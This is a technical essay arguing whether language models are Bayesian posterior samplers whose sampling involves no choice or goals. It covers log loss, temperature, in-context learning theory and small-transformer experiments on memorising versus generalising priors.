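# Language models as Bayesian posterior samplers, and whether sampling can be choosing

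## The argument and the ideas it needs

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given the opening of a document, the network assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. A program can write new text by drawing one piece at random according to those probabilities, adding it to the document and repeating. The GPT, Claude and Llama models all work this way.

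Bayesian statistics offers one account of what such a network learns. An ideal predictor would infer from the text so far what sort of source is producing it, such as a tax lawyer or a ten-year-old, and would use those beliefs to forecast the next piece. A system that draws its output at random from that forecast is called a *posterior sampler*, because statisticians call beliefs updated on evidence a "posterior". Some writers conclude from such accounts that a system that only samples from its beliefs makes no choices and has no goals, whatever its output looks like. This matters for how dangerous such systems could become and who is responsible for what they produce. Whether the conclusion follows depends on the details of training and sampling.

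### Tokens, probabilities and log loss

The pieces, called *tokens*, can be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or emojis. A model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, and for any stretch of text (the context) it computes a score for each one. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of them all, so that the probabilities are positive and sum to one. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with the context "So long and thanks for" and the vocabulary cut down to four tokens. Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

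Training starts with a network that predicts poorly and a very large body of text. At each position, a program computes a penalty called the *log loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the text continues with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, about 0.82. If it continues with "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, about 2.53. The probabilities of other tokens matter only because raising them leaves less for the right one. Each halving of the right token's probability adds about 0.69 to the loss, and a probability of zero makes the loss infinite. Gradient descent then makes small changes to the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) in whatever direction lowers the average loss, and the cycle repeats across the corpus. Throughout training, the model predicts each token from the real text before it, never from its own earlier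 predictions.

Developers also use the average loss to measure a trained predictor. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given "I really like", and we look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". We do the same for the other tokens, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of this number in November 2026. Pachocki (2026) writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most techniques in modern AI harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus. If he is right, a claim about what prediction amounts to applies to much more than systems that only complete text.

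### Rollouts and temperature

To turn a forecast into text, a program draws a token at random according to the forecast probabilities ("all" 44 times in a hundred), appends it to the context and runs the model again. With "all" in place, the probability of "the" rises from 0.33 to 0.77. The program repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end. The resulting continuation is a *rollout*. Its later tokens depend on its earlier ones, because the model conditions on its own past output just as it does on text a person typed. Jurafsky and Martin call this drawing "choosing" a token, which is ordinary usage in the field and doesn't establish whether the model makes a choice in any richer sense.

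Most systems adjust the probabilities before drawing. *Temperature* is a number by which the program divides every score before it applies softmax. A value below 1 stretches the differences between scores, so that likely tokens become likelier still, and a value above 1 flattens them. For the four-token example, Jurafsky and Martin give these probabilities:

| Next token | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 10 |
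|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token and tends to produce generic, repetitive prose. Without any adjustment, sampling can spoil a sentence with an odd token. Each odd token is improbable, but there are so many that one turns up fairly often. Developers therefore usually lower the temperature or exclude the least likely tokens. This matters for the Bayesian account because a rollout is a draw from the model's own forecast only at temperature 1 with no tokens excluded.

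### Base models and post-trained models

A *base model* is a language model trained only on next-token prediction. Developers usually train it further. Jurafsky and Martin describe a stage in which the model learns from instructions paired with correct responses, still under log loss, and a later one in which it learns from pairs of responses that people have labelled as accepted or rejected. The later stage often uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded output more probable. The result is a *post-trained model*, such as the chatbots the public uses. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, credits the reinforcement learning stage with teaching models to write code, solve science problems and behave as helpful assistants. Raschka instead attributes a model's knowledge to pre-training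 and says that post-training lets the model access it. The Bayesian account fits base models most directly because they are trained only to predict.

### Two players and one forecast

Suppose two players, one careful and one careless, produced a file of many game records. Each record comes from one player and marks each move "good" or "bad". The careful player makes a good move with probability 0.9 and the careless player with probability 0.5, regardless of earlier moves. Each player produced half the records, and the records don't name the player. A predictor reads a record move by move and predicts the next mark.

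The player is the *source*, the hidden process that produced the text. Before the first move, the predictor gives each source a probability of 0.5. These starting probabilities are its *prior*, and its forecast of a good move is the average of the two players' rates, 0.7. When a good move appears, the predictor updates by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each source's prior by the probability of a good move from that source, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the results add up to one.

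P(careful | good) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.70 ≈ 0.643

The updated probabilities, 0.643 for the careful player and 0.357 for the careless one, are the *posterior*. To forecast the next move, the predictor averages the two players' rates again, now weighting them by the posterior.

P(next good | good) = 0.643 × 0.9 + 0.357 × 0.5 ≈ 0.757

This averaged forecast is the *posterior predictive*. A second good move raises the posterior for the careful player to 0.764 and the forecast to 0.806. If the first move had been bad, the posterior would have fallen to 0.167 and the forecast to 0.567. Over a long record, the posterior concentrates on one player, and the forecast settles near 0.9 or 0.5.

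The forecast of 0.757 combines the players' own unreliability with the predictor's uncertainty about which of them is playing, and neither player makes good moves at that rate. Sampling at temperature 0.5 raises the probability of a good move from 0.757 to 0.907, so the next move in a rollout would be good slightly more often than the careful player's moves are.

The same average can describe real text. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, write it for language models, with a "latent concept" in the role of the source. When the sources form a list, it reads:

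p(next | text) = Σ p(next | source, text) × p(source | text)

with the sum running over all sources. In their example a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and breaks off after "Marie Curie was". The language model GPT-3 gives its largest probability to "Polish". On their account the first two statements raise the posterior of one source, biographical text that passes from a name to a nationality, and the forecast follows. Getting better at a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights, is *in-context learning*. A source therefore need not be a person. It can be a topic or a task, or something as bare as a biased coin: Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained a small network on sequences of zeros and ones in which the chance of a one was either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal prior probability, which is the two-player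 example with other numbers.

In these examples somebody wrote down the list of sources and their prior, which nobody does for a language model. If a trained network behaves as the formula describes, it must have learned both the sources and their prior from the corpus. The formula doesn't require any part of the network to represent "the careful player".

### Drawing a source and drawing a token

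The phrase "posterior sampler" can mean two things. In the example, suppose a record shows one good move and a program has to continue it. The program could draw a player, the careful one with probability 0.643, and let that player make all the remaining moves. Or it could draw each move from the average, without ever drawing a player, and update the posterior after each move as if that move had already been in the record.

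Only the first method fixes a player before drawing the moves, but if the arithmetic is exact, nobody could tell the two methods apart from the finished records. For example, the probability that the next two moves are both good is 0.643 × 0.9² + 0.357 × 0.5² when a player is drawn first, and 0.757 × 0.806 when the moves are drawn from the average. Both come to 0.61.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who thinks of an object is committed to it for the rest of the game. The paper argues that a chatbot told to think of an object without naming it makes no such commitment and only produces answers that fit its earlier ones. If the guesser gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the guesser then regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different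 object that fits just as well. A player who had settled on an object at the start could not do that. The paper mentions a simple remedy, letting the model write the object down in a passage hidden from the guesser. The sampled object then stays in the context, and every later answer depends on it.

Answering without a fixed object is hard because each answer has to agree with all the earlier ones. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model that agrees its object is heavier than an elephant and later agrees that it is lighter than a cat. An exact posterior predictive would give the second answer zero probability, so such a contradiction departs from the Bayesian ideal, while naming a different object on a second try does not.

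Researchers have also built networks that sample in the other sense. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes how Reuter and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network used in most language models, to take in a dataset and return draws of the hidden variables behind it. An ordinary language model returns tokens, so calling it a posterior sampler means that its outputs are random draws from the posterior predictive.

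### Four premises

With these ideas in place, the argument that language models pursue nothing takes four premises:

1. Training on log loss leads a model towards the posterior predictive.
2. Trained language models are close to that ideal.
3. To draw from a belief distribution is to report a belief and not to choose.
4. What only reports beliefs pursues nothing.

So language models pursue nothing.

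The premises need different kinds of evidence. We can work out mathematically what log loss favours, given assumptions about where the text comes from. We have to measure how close actual networks come to that, and the answer could differ between a small network trained on coin tosses and a large one trained on the web, or between a base model and the same model after post-training. The steps from drawing a sample to reporting, and from reporting to pursuing nothing, depend on what choosing and pursuing are.

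The argument is testable only if "pursue" has a definite meaning. A system pursues a goal if it selects outputs because of their effects, so it would select differently if those effects changed. A chess player who gives up a queen to force mate would keep the queen if the sacrifice no longer led to mate. A predictor might write down the same sacrifice only because a strong player's game record would probably continue that way. In that case, it would write the move even if no one was playing.

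The conclusion applies to the model, not to the *simulated character*, the writer or speaker whose behaviour a rollout reproduces. A rollout in the manner of the careful player shows somebody trying to win, which is compatible with the argument. Shanahan and colleagues make the same distinction, writing that a character can appear to have goals while the simulator, the base model together with its sampling procedure, has no agency, preferences or goals of its own. They also deny that the simulator has beliefs. The argument doesn't need this further claim, which is in tension with the premise that a draw reports a belief.

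Other writers defend other parts of the argument. In *FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism?*, porby argues that a language model approximates Bayesian inference and has no reason to care about the state of the outside world. In porby's view, this matters for safety because such a model would have no motive to hide its workings, and developers could use its abilities without first giving a powerful optimiser the right values. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues from the nature of agency, without using the Bayesian premises, that random sampling is neither choice nor authorship. Keshet concludes that the people and institutions that design, deploy and use these systems remain responsible for what the systems do.

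## Why next-token training leads towards Bayesian prediction

The argument's first premise has a short proof for text drawn from a mixture of sources, but it could fail for real models where the proof's assumptions don't hold.

### What log loss favours

Suppose the file from the two-player example holds 200 records of two moves each, 100 from each player, and the results match the expected frequencies exactly. The careful player opens with a good move in 90 records and the careless player in 50, for a total of 140. The second move is also good in 81 of the careful player's 90 and 25 of the careless player's 50, for a total of 106. So among the records that open with a good move, the next move is good in 106 out of 140, or 0.757. Counting gives the same number as Bayes' rule did because the careful player is overrepresented among the records that open well. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019)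 call such data "Bayes-filtered" in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*.

A network trained on this file has to give the same forecast all 140 times the context "good" occurs, because its input doesn't include the player's name. If it gives a second good move the probability *q*, its average loss there is −0.757 ln *q* − 0.243 ln(1 − *q*). The loss is lowest at *q* = 0.757, where it is 0.554. The loss is 0.639 for a forecast of 0.9, which assumes the player is certainly the careful one, and 0.562 for a forecast of 0.7, which ignores the first move.

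Ortega and colleagues give the general proof. Write P for the true probabilities and π(text) for the probability the model gives to a text. The expected loss is

−Σ P(source) Σ P(text | source) ln π(text)

where the first sum runs over sources and the second over texts. The model's term, ln π(text), doesn't depend on the source, so we can add up the sources first. With P(text) = Σ P(source) P(text | source), the expected loss becomes

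−Σ P(text) ln π(text) = entropy of P + KL(P ‖ π)

The entropy depends only on the text, so training cannot change it. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of ln(P(text) / π(text)) over texts drawn from P. It is never negative and is zero only when π equals P. The best possible model therefore gives every text its true probability, and so gives every next token its true probability given the text so far. For a mixture of sources, that next-token probability is the posterior predictive.

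The log probability of a text is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so the loss is a sum of separate losses, one for each position. In the two-player example, the lowest achievable average loss is 0.611 on the first move and 0.593 on the second. Over a long record it falls towards 0.509, the average loss of somebody who knows which player is playing. Any network that reaches the minimum must therefore predict late moves better than early ones. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) concludes that in-context learning is a mathematical consequence of low next-token loss, whatever the network's design. The paper limits this claim to prompts that resemble the training text.

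Not knowing the source adds little to the total loss. P(text) is a sum over sources, so it is at least as large as the true source's term, P(source) × P(text | source). Taking logarithms shows that the total loss of an exact posterior predictive exceeds that of a predictor that is given the source by at most −ln P(source). This bound is 0.69 for the two players and 13.8 for a source with a prior of one in a million, however long the record is.

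### What the proof assumes

The proof describes the best possible predictor, which a trained network may not be. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) write in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* that a transformer would equal this predictor if it had sufficient capacity, infinite data and perfect optimisation.

On a finite corpus, a predictor reaches the lowest training loss by memorising. Once the opening words match only one document, it gives that document's next word a probability of one. This predictor is also an exact posterior predictive, with each document in the corpus as a source. Minimising log loss on a finite corpus therefore doesn't by itself lead to sources such as "tax lawyer" or "biography". Something else has to favour them, such as limited capacity or the solutions gradient descent tends to find. Aswadi and colleagues cite experiments in which small transformers, trained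 on enough different tasks, moved away from the memorising solution even though it had the lower expected loss.

The proof also assumes that sources wrote the text. Even without this assumption, log loss on any corpus favours the true probability of the next token given the text so far. Describing that probability as an average over sources is a further step, and there are many ways to do it for the same text, such as by author, topic or task. The description is informative if the sources have stable habits that account for much of the text.

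The last assumption is that prompts resemble the training text. The KL divergence adds up the forecasting errors in all contexts, weighting each by how often its context occurs. If a context makes up a billionth of the training text, its error is divided by a billion. The forecast for a context that never occurs doesn't affect the loss.

Suppose a third player, absent from the file, makes only bad moves. After 50 of them, an exact posterior predictive would put almost all its weight on the careless player and forecast a good move with probability 0.5. That forecast would stay near 0.5 however many more bad moves followed, because the prior contains no player who makes only bad moves. A trained network might do better or worse, since records like this almost never occur in the file and the loss barely constrains its forecast for them. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context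 Learning* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) separates "skill recognition", which picks out a source seen in training, from "skill learning", which acquires a new one from the prompt, and uses the Bayesian account to explain only recognition.

### How a network might compute the forecast

The proof specifies the output but not how the network computes it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, uses the term "amortized" inference for learning a computationally demanding inference rule once, during training, and reusing it on every prompt without applying Bayes' rule to an explicit prior.

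Ortega and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which reads one item at a time and keeps a memory, on sequences of ten tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the ideal probability to assign to heads on the next toss is the number of heads so far plus one, divided by the number of tosses so far plus two. An ideal predictor needs to remember only the numbers of heads and tails, so heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads should leave it in the same state. The network's memory states, when plotted, formed a grid very similar to the one expected from this rule. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, later found similar agreement in behaviour and computational structure on a range of prediction and decision tasks.

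Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for in-context learning in transformers. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2023) reviews work on induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what followed it, and work that likens in-context learning to gradient descent or regression carried out inside the network. These mechanisms are compatible with the Bayesian account because a network can compute a posterior predictive in many ways. *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (Kang, Lee and Cheng, 2026) gives an example for one statistical problem, Gaussian process regression, which fits an unknown curve to noisy points. The paper constructs transformer weights that compute the mean and variance of the posterior predictive by successive approximation, with an error that shrinks exponentially as layers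 are added. The network does this without listing possible curves and their probabilities. The construction proves that a transformer can work this way, but not that training produces such weights.

### Why prompts of examples work

The Bayesian account of in-context learning began with Xie and colleagues. They studied prompts made of worked examples, where training on ordinary documents constrains a model's predictions least.

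In this theory, a hidden Markov model generates each document. It moves from one hidden state to another with fixed transition probabilities, and each state produces a token. The source, or concept, is the table of transition probabilities. The process draws one concept at the start of each document and uses it throughout. In biographies, for example, the concept makes a nationality likely after a name and an occupation likely after a nationality. To predict such a document well, a language model has to infer the concept from the opening.

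A biography would follow "Albert Einstein was German" with an occupation, but the prompt starts again with "Mahatma Gandhi". These unnatural joins between examples make the whole prompt improbable under every concept. Inference can still work, because the posterior depends only on how the concepts compare with each other. If the joins are about equally improbable under all concepts, they roughly cancel, and the text within the examples determines which concept the posterior favors.

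The theorem turns this into a condition on the average evidence that one example provides against any rival to the concept that produced the examples. This evidence is the KL divergence between the two concepts' forecasts for each token, summed over the example. It must exceed the sum of two error terms, which bound how far the start of an example and the separator between examples can mislead. If the evidence is 1.5 per example and the errors total 1.0, each new example multiplies the rival's odds by about *e*^−0.5, or 0.61, and after 20 examples the odds have fallen by a factor of about 22,000. Longer examples make the condition easier to meet because they add evidence without adding boundaries between examples.

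When every rival satisfies the condition, the model's most probable answer approaches the best possible answer as the number of examples grows. Some rivals may be too similar to the true concept to satisfy it. Xie and colleagues show that, under further assumptions, the error still shrinks as the examples get longer, because similar concepts give similar answers. The theorem assumes that the model fits the training distribution exactly and that the prompt's concept is among those in training. It covers only the most probable answer, so it applies more directly to greedy decoding than to sampling.

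To test the idea on trained networks, Xie and colleagues built an artificial dataset called GINC. Five concepts, equally likely, produced 1,000 documents with about 10 million tokens in total. The prompts contained up to 64 examples, each 3 to 10 tokens long, and the networks had to give the most probable final token. Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples, as the theory predicts. The researchers compared transformers of three sizes with an LSTM, an older recurrent design. With 64 examples of 10 tokens each, averaged over five training runs, they found:

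| Network | Loss on new documents (50-token vocabulary) | Accuracy, 50 tokens | Accuracy, 100 tokens | Accuracy, 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60.2% | 67.4% | 92.8% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81.2% | 84.6% | 98.4% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 84.7% | 88.7% | 98.1% |
| LSTM | 1.35 | 95.8% | 95.8% | 99.2% |

A larger vocabulary makes the task easier because each token reveals more about the hidden state. With 50 tokens, the LSTM had a slightly higher loss on documents than the 16-layer transformer, but its accuracy on the prompts was 11 percentage points higher. Loss on documents therefore did not determine how well a network handled prompts, as one would expect if such prompts carry almost no weight in the loss. Xie and colleagues suggest that LSTMs may do well because they resemble hidden Markov models.

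In-context learning depended on the mixture of concepts in the training data. When the researchers trained a transformer on documents from a single concept, extra examples in the prompt didn't help. In-context learning also failed when they trained on random transitions between tokens, although that data included every possible transition. It failed on prompts from five new concepts too, as it would for an exact Bayesian predictor whose prior left them out. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, which fits the Bayesian account less well because the order of independent examples carries no information about the concept.

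Xie and colleagues also tested their prediction that longer examples improve accuracy, using GPT-3 on a passage-completion task. Accuracy was 70.7% with five longer examples and 69.8% with five short ones. Repeating the short examples to make the prompt longer gave 69.6%, so extra length helped only when it added new information. The differences are in the predicted direction but very small.

Later theory relaxed the assumptions. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, dropped the hidden Markov models and proved that for a general mixture of tasks a limited number of examples is enough, provided that no task is too rare and the tasks are distinct enough. Zhou and colleagues describe an extension by Jeon and colleagues, who bounded the error by ln *N* divided by the length of the prompt, where *N* is the number of sources in the mixture. This has the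 same form as the extra loss from not knowing the source, since *N* equally likely sources each have a prior of 1/*N*. Gong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Auto-Regressive Next-Token Prediction*, allowed each token of a prompt to depend on the ones before it, as in real language, whereas earlier work had mostly assumed independent pairs of inputs and labels. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) addresses the assumption of a perfect fit by studying the gap between a trained transformer and the Bayesian predictor. The gap depends on the number and length of the training prompts, and the paper reports that it nearly vanishes with enough training.

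### Bayesian prediction without a source inside

All of these theories assume that sources exist. A result from the 1930s instead derives their existence from a property of the forecasts.

An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. After n draws, r of them red, the probability that the next ball is red is (r + 1)/(n + 2). This is also the ideal forecast of heads after r heads in n tosses of a coin whose bias was picked uniformly at random between 0 and 1. So nobody could tell a record of the urn's draws from a record of that coin's tosses, even though the urn has no hidden bias, only a rule for adding balls.

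What the urn and the coin share is *exchangeability*: reordering a sequence doesn't change its probability. Red, red, blue has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, and red, blue, red has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4. Both are 1/12. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of this kind:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ P(x₁ | source) × … × P(xₙ | source) dP(source)

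The sequence has the same distribution as one produced by drawing a source from a prior and then drawing every item independently from that source, and only one prior gives that distribution.

*Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (Ye and Namkoong, 2024) applies this to models that predict one item after another. If a model gives a sequence the same probability in any order, its forecasts are posterior predictives for some prior, whether or not anything inside the model represents a source. When the model generates a long run of draws from the urn, the share of reds settles near some number, which plays the role of the source. This number differs from run to run, and its distribution over many runs is the prior. *Deep de Finetti* (2023) also connects fitting such a model to Bayesian inference about a hidden source.

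The theorem doesn't apply directly to language, because "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have different probabilities. Ye and Namkoong apply it only to larger units whose order is arbitrary, such as documents or question-and-answer pairs. Aswadi and colleagues use a version in which the probability of a sequence depends only on its first token and on how often each token follows each other token. Diaconis and Freedman proved that if every token also keeps recurring, such a sequence is a mixture of Markov chains, which is still simpler than real text because each token in a chain depends only on the one before it.

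De Finetti's theorem applies to a transformer only if the transformer's own distribution is exchangeable, as *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) makes explicit. Exchangeable training data is not enough, because most transformers encode each token's position and can learn to depend on it. The effect of reordering in GINC suggests that trained networks may lack this property. Researchers have tested large models for a weaker requirement, the martingale property, which a later section covers.

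### One rollout, one source

Although the forecast averages over sources, a rollout from an exact posterior predictive has the same distribution as a continuation written entirely by one source drawn from the posterior. In the two-player example, the probability of two moves was the same whether we drew a player first or drew each move from the average.

The proof takes a few lines. Let *x* be the context, *s* a source, and *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on the tokens of the rollout. The program draws the first token with probability

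p(y₁ | x) = Σ p(s | x) p(y₁ | s, x)

It appends the token to the context, and Bayes' rule gives the new posterior:

p(s | x, y₁) = p(s | x) p(y₁ | s, x) / p(y₁ | x)

The program then draws the second token from the forecast that this posterior implies, Σ p(s | x, y₁) p(y₂ | s, x, y₁). To get the probability of both tokens, multiply the two forecasts. The factor p(y₁ | x) cancels against the denominator, which leaves

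p(y₁, y₂ | x) = Σ p(s | x) p(y₁ | s, x) p(y₂ | s, x, y₁)

The right-hand side is the probability of drawing a source from the posterior and then drawing both tokens from that source. Each further token adds a factor inside the sum, and the same cancellation occurs, so the result holds for continuations of any length.

In the two-player example, a rollout of 1,000 moves after one good move will have about 90% good moves with probability 0.643 and about 50% with probability 0.357. It will almost never have about 76%, although the forecast probability of a good first move was 0.757. A program that drew every move at that fixed rate would produce about 76% every time. The rollout differs because each drawn move becomes evidence in the context, so the posterior concentrates on one player.

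The result requires exact forecasts, a temperature of 1 and no excluded tokens. The sampler must also write the whole continuation itself, because once an environment responds to its actions, treating those actions as evidence can mislead it. Within these limits, the result is useful in practice. Aswadi and colleagues generate many rollouts from a small transformer and use them to infer which prior and posterior it has learned.

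Most training text comes from people, who write for a purpose. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) describes a corpus as the work of people who have beliefs and desires, form an intention to communicate something, and then write the text. The model is trained only on the text. If it begins a sentence about the best evidence concerning rutabagas and happens to sample the word "sentient", a plausible continuation has to fit the other beliefs of someone who thinks rutabagas are sentient. Andreas notes that the model starts with no commitment to any set of beliefs, and that each sampled token adds information about the writer. The effect on the rest of the text is the same as if there had been a writer from the start.

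Andreas tested this on an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed a different set, and a third believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Each article had one unnamed author, who wrote ten statements consistent with their beliefs. Andreas trained an LSTM on 10,000 articles and then sampled new ones. Of these, 31% were consistent with the first type of author, 33% with the second, and 36% only with the third. These proportions are close to those in the corpus, whereas a model that blended its authors would have produced mostly articles of the third type. A linear classifier identified the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When Andreas started the network in the average state for the first type, 89% of its output was of that type.

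Andreas concludes that this model as a whole is not an agent with communicative intent, since its beliefs change from one sample to the next, but that it can imitate individual authors. The same reasoning applies to aims. If the posterior settles on a salesperson trying to close a deal, an exact sampler continues as that salesperson would, including any remarks that make sense only as steps towards the sale. Each rollout therefore follows one writer's aims, though not all text has a single writer with an aim. The source of a forum thread is the whole group of participants, and Andreas points out that automated processes produce some of the training text.

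Andreas also gives an example in which GPT-3 contradicts the story it is continuing. The narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, but GPT-3 added that their mother had always made it for them. If coherent people had written the training text, an exact posterior sampler would rarely produce this contradiction. However, Andreas used greedy decoding on a post-trained version of GPT-3, so the passage wasn't sampled from a base model's forecast, and the equivalence doesn't strictly apply.

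## How small transformers compare with exact Bayesian answers

The second premise, that trained models come close to the posterior predictive, is easiest to test when the experimenter defines the sources and the prior. The experimenter draws a source from the prior, generates a sequence from it, repeats this millions of times and trains a small transformer on these sequences. The same prior determines the exact posterior predictive, so the experimenter can check each of the network's forecasts against it.

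Most of these studies use one of three kinds of source, called tasks. An urn holds balls of several colours in unknown proportions, and the sequence records draws with replacement. A linear regression has a hidden list of weights, and the sequence alternates inputs with outputs. Each output is a weighted sum of its inputs plus noise. A Markov chain is a table of probabilities for moving from each token to the next.

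Müller and colleagues also put the recipe to practical use in 2022, when they introduced prior-data fitted networks, which are transformers trained on simulated datasets. Given a real dataset, these networks return an approximate posterior predictive distribution without further training. Kang and colleagues cite a finding that the networks' 95% intervals for Gaussian process regression are virtually indistinguishable from the exact ones.

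### Two priors to compare with

Suppose an experimenter picks two urns at random, with every proportion of red balls equally likely, and draws all the training sequences from them. One urn has 20% red balls and the other has 80%. A *memorising predictor* gives each of these two urns a prior of 0.5 and every other urn zero. A *generalising predictor* uses the same prior the experimenter picked from, so it treats every proportion of red as equally likely. Both apply Bayes' rule exactly.

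After 60 reds in 100 draws, the generalising predictor forecasts red with probability 61/102, about 0.60. The memorising predictor forecasts 0.80, because it gives prior probability only to the 80% and 20% urns, and the 80% urn is about a trillion times as likely as the 20% urn to produce this record. The 0.80 forecast is bad for a new urn with 60% red. On fresh sequences from the two training urns, however, no predictor has a lower expected log loss than the memorising one.

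Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested whether a transformer learns to memorise its training tasks or to generalise beyond them. Each task was a list of eight weights drawn from a normal distribution, and each sequence held up to 16 input–output pairs. They fixed the set of tasks, which in some runs numbered about a million, but generated new inputs and noise for every sequence, so the network could memorise tasks but not sequences. They trained on squared error, for which the best forecast is the mean of the posterior predictive. The memorising forecast averages the training tasks, weighting each by how well it fits the pairs so far. The generalising forecast is ridge regression, a standard method that fits the pairs while shrinking the weights towards zero.

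With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the memorising predictor and did poorly on new tasks. As the number of training tasks grew, it approached ridge regression much faster than the memorising predictor did. At 32,768 training tasks, it did as well as ridge regression on new tasks, but its loss on the training tasks was higher than the memorising predictor's.

Longer training reduced that excess loss only below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, where more sequences from the same tasks moved the forecasts towards the memorising predictor. Above the threshold, more sequences moved them towards ridge regression, although the network had already seen about 3,900 sequences from each task. Raventós and colleagues found the same threshold whether they enlarged the training batches or trained for more steps.

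To test whether the network simply couldn't store so many tasks precisely, the researchers blurred the memorising predictor's prior, replacing each training task with a cloud of similar tasks, and tuned the amount of blur for the best performance on new tasks. The transformer still did better. Capacity does affect the threshold, though. A smaller transformer had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and adding layers or width raised it. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered it. When the researchers increased the length of each task's list from 8 to 16 and then 32, the threshold roughly doubled each time, whereas the number of tasks needed to cover the space of possibilities grows exponentially with the length.

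Raventós and colleagues conclude that Bayesian inference on the training distribution cannot fully explain in-context learning, and call the behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian. But ridge regression is also an exact Bayesian answer, for a broader prior. The result therefore weakens the claim that training leads to the posterior predictive for the training distribution. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that the network's forecasts are a posterior predictive for some prior.

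### Accuracy against complexity

Networks that end up memorising their training tasks often generalise first. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on between 1 and 32,768 regression tasks. With 16 to 128 tasks, the loss on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose again as the network specialised in its training tasks, a pattern called *transient generalisation*. With 362 tasks or more, the network approached ridge regression and stayed there. This threshold is far lower than for the eight-layer network of Raventós and colleagues, so the number of tasks alone doesn't determine which prior a network ends up with.

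To explain the sequence, Carroll and colleagues borrow a result about Bayesian inference over a network's weights. After *n* training samples, such inference favours the solution with the lowest value of

n × loss + λ × ln n

where λ measures complexity, roughly as the number of parameters a solution effectively uses. Suppose memorising lowers the loss by 0.01 per sample but has a λ that is higher by 50. It becomes the better solution once 0.01*n* exceeds 50 ln *n*, which happens at about 54,500 samples. With more training tasks the two predictors give more similar forecasts, so memorising gains less. If it gains only 0.005, the switch comes at about 117,000 samples, and later still if memorising the extra tasks also raises λ. With few tasks, memorising is both simpler and more accurate, and the network should go straight to it. With very many tasks, training should end before the switch.

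Estimates of λ from the trained networks partly agreed with this explanation. For memorising networks, λ rose with the number of tasks and passed the value for ridge regression roughly where transient generalisation began. Unexpectedly, it levelled off above 32 tasks, which suggests that those networks had not fully memorised their tasks. Gradient descent also differs from Bayesian inference over weights, and Carroll and colleagues offer the formula as a qualitative guide.

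Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned the same trade-off into numerical predictions for urns, regression and a classification task. They model the network's forecast as a mixture:

forecast = w × memorising forecast + (1 − w) × generalising forecast

ln(w / (1 − w)) = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 × (K_mem^β − K_gen^β)

Here *N* is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss is on the training data. K_mem and K_gen are the complexities of the two predictors, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data needed to run each one. Early in training, the complexity term is larger than the loss term and *w* is small. As *N* increases, the loss term grows to match it.

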